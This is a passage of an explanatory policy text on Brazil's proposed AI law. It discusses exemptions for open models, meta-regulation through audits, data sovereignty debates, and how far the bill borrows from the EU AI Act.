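Lighter duties could help limit market concentration, since CADE warned in 2024 that heavy compliance costs might entrench established companies. Lighter duties would not, however, give small developers computing power or data. An exemption based on openness alone would also benefit some of the largest technology companies, which release open models. If the aim is to help new competitors, the exemption should also take the developer's size into account.

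### European platform law as meta-regulation

In 2023 Zingales discussed the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, as a case of meta-regulation. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also take measures against those risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission checks how well they do this and can fine them. Platforms choose many of the measures themselves, so the Commission mainly supervises how they manage risk.

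The algorithmic impact assessment in Brazil's AI bill is similar, since companies choose their own safeguards and regulators review the results. Under the government's bill, regulators could also demand an audit or move a system into another risk class. The bans in article 13, by contrast, leave companies no choice about how to manage the risk.

Meta-regulation works only if the supervisor can recognise a poor assessment, since the company knows its own system best. The staffing of the ANPD and the sectoral agencies therefore matters as much as the wording of the duty. The European Digital Services Act requires yearly audits, which give the Commission a second opinion, whereas the Brazilian government's bill calls for audits only when regulators think them necessary. Describing the Digital Services Act as meta-regulation does not commit Zingales to the same method for AI in Brazil.

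### Inequality and data sovereignty in Latin America

Zingales has written editorials with Luca Belli on AI from a regional perspective. In *Data protection and artificial intelligence inequalities and regulations in Latin America*, Belli and Zingales (2022) discuss control over personal data together with the unequal effects of AI, both of which the bill also covers. Their 2025 editorial concerns sovereign and integrated data governance. "Sovereign" here usually means that a country can decide how others store and use its data, and "integrated" may refer to cooperation across the region or across fields of law.

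Sovereignty is also a theme of the debate on the bill. At the September hearing, Alexandre Amorim, who heads the federal data-processing company Serpro, called for national control over data and the systems that process it. Virgílio Almeida, the computer scientist from Minas Gerais, thought complete digital sovereignty unrealistic and preferred "strategic autonomy", in which Brazil chooses the areas it wants to control. Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management objected to article 69, which requires all government AI systems to promote Brazilian AI. He wanted a guideline instead, so that public bodies could still adopt useful systems.

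Gaya's objection shows how sovereignty and equality can conflict. A poor municipality might serve its residents better with a foreign system that works today than with a Brazilian one still in development. The editorials' themes don't show which of the two Belli and Zingales would put first.

Saverino and colleagues cite another article by Belli for the criticism that Brazil's proposed AI framework contradicts existing consumer and data protection law. Zingales did not co-write that article, which came out in April 2023, a month before Pacheco introduced the bill.

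### Is Brazil copying the EU AI Act?

Mendes and Kira argue in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) that Brazil is following its own path. They acknowledge that Pacheco's bill resembled the European law in its definition of AI, risk-based approach and list of high-risk uses. But it also gave individuals rights and ways to enforce them, and set rules on civil liability. They link this choice to Brazil's inequality, noting that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the jurists' commission that drafted the original text, so she knows its reasoning well but is also defending her own work.

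Saverino and colleagues put more weight on Brazil's borrowing from the EU. They describe the bill as "grounded in the European A.I. Act", with some differences, and say that European influence in Brazil began before the EU had adopted its law. Across Latin America they expect "selective adaptation", in which countries adjust the European framework to local institutions and budgets. They also point out that the EU has less leverage over AI rules than it had over data protection, because it makes data transfers easier for countries with equivalent privacy laws, but the AI Act offers no similar reward.

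The difference between the EU and Brazil over rights has narrowed since 2023. The final EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems, and the Senate text now limits its own right to an explanation to high-risk systems. The Senate text still goes further by giving affected people a right to human review. The EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty of companies but gives individuals no matching right.

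Brazil has taken much of its risk framework from Europe, but its system of supervision is largely its own. EU countries choose their own authorities to check AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Brazil would rely on a federal network, with the data protection authority writing general rules and, if the government's bill passes, ministers setting its direction.

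In an opinion piece for Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), the lawyer Priscila Ferreira argues that Brazil has copied Europe's risk categories without the institutions needed to apply them. She notes that the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, whereas 33% of the European start-ups surveyed thought their own products would be. Companies in Brazil could face the same uncertainty with less guidance, unless the ANPD and the sectoral agencies explain early how they will apply the categories.
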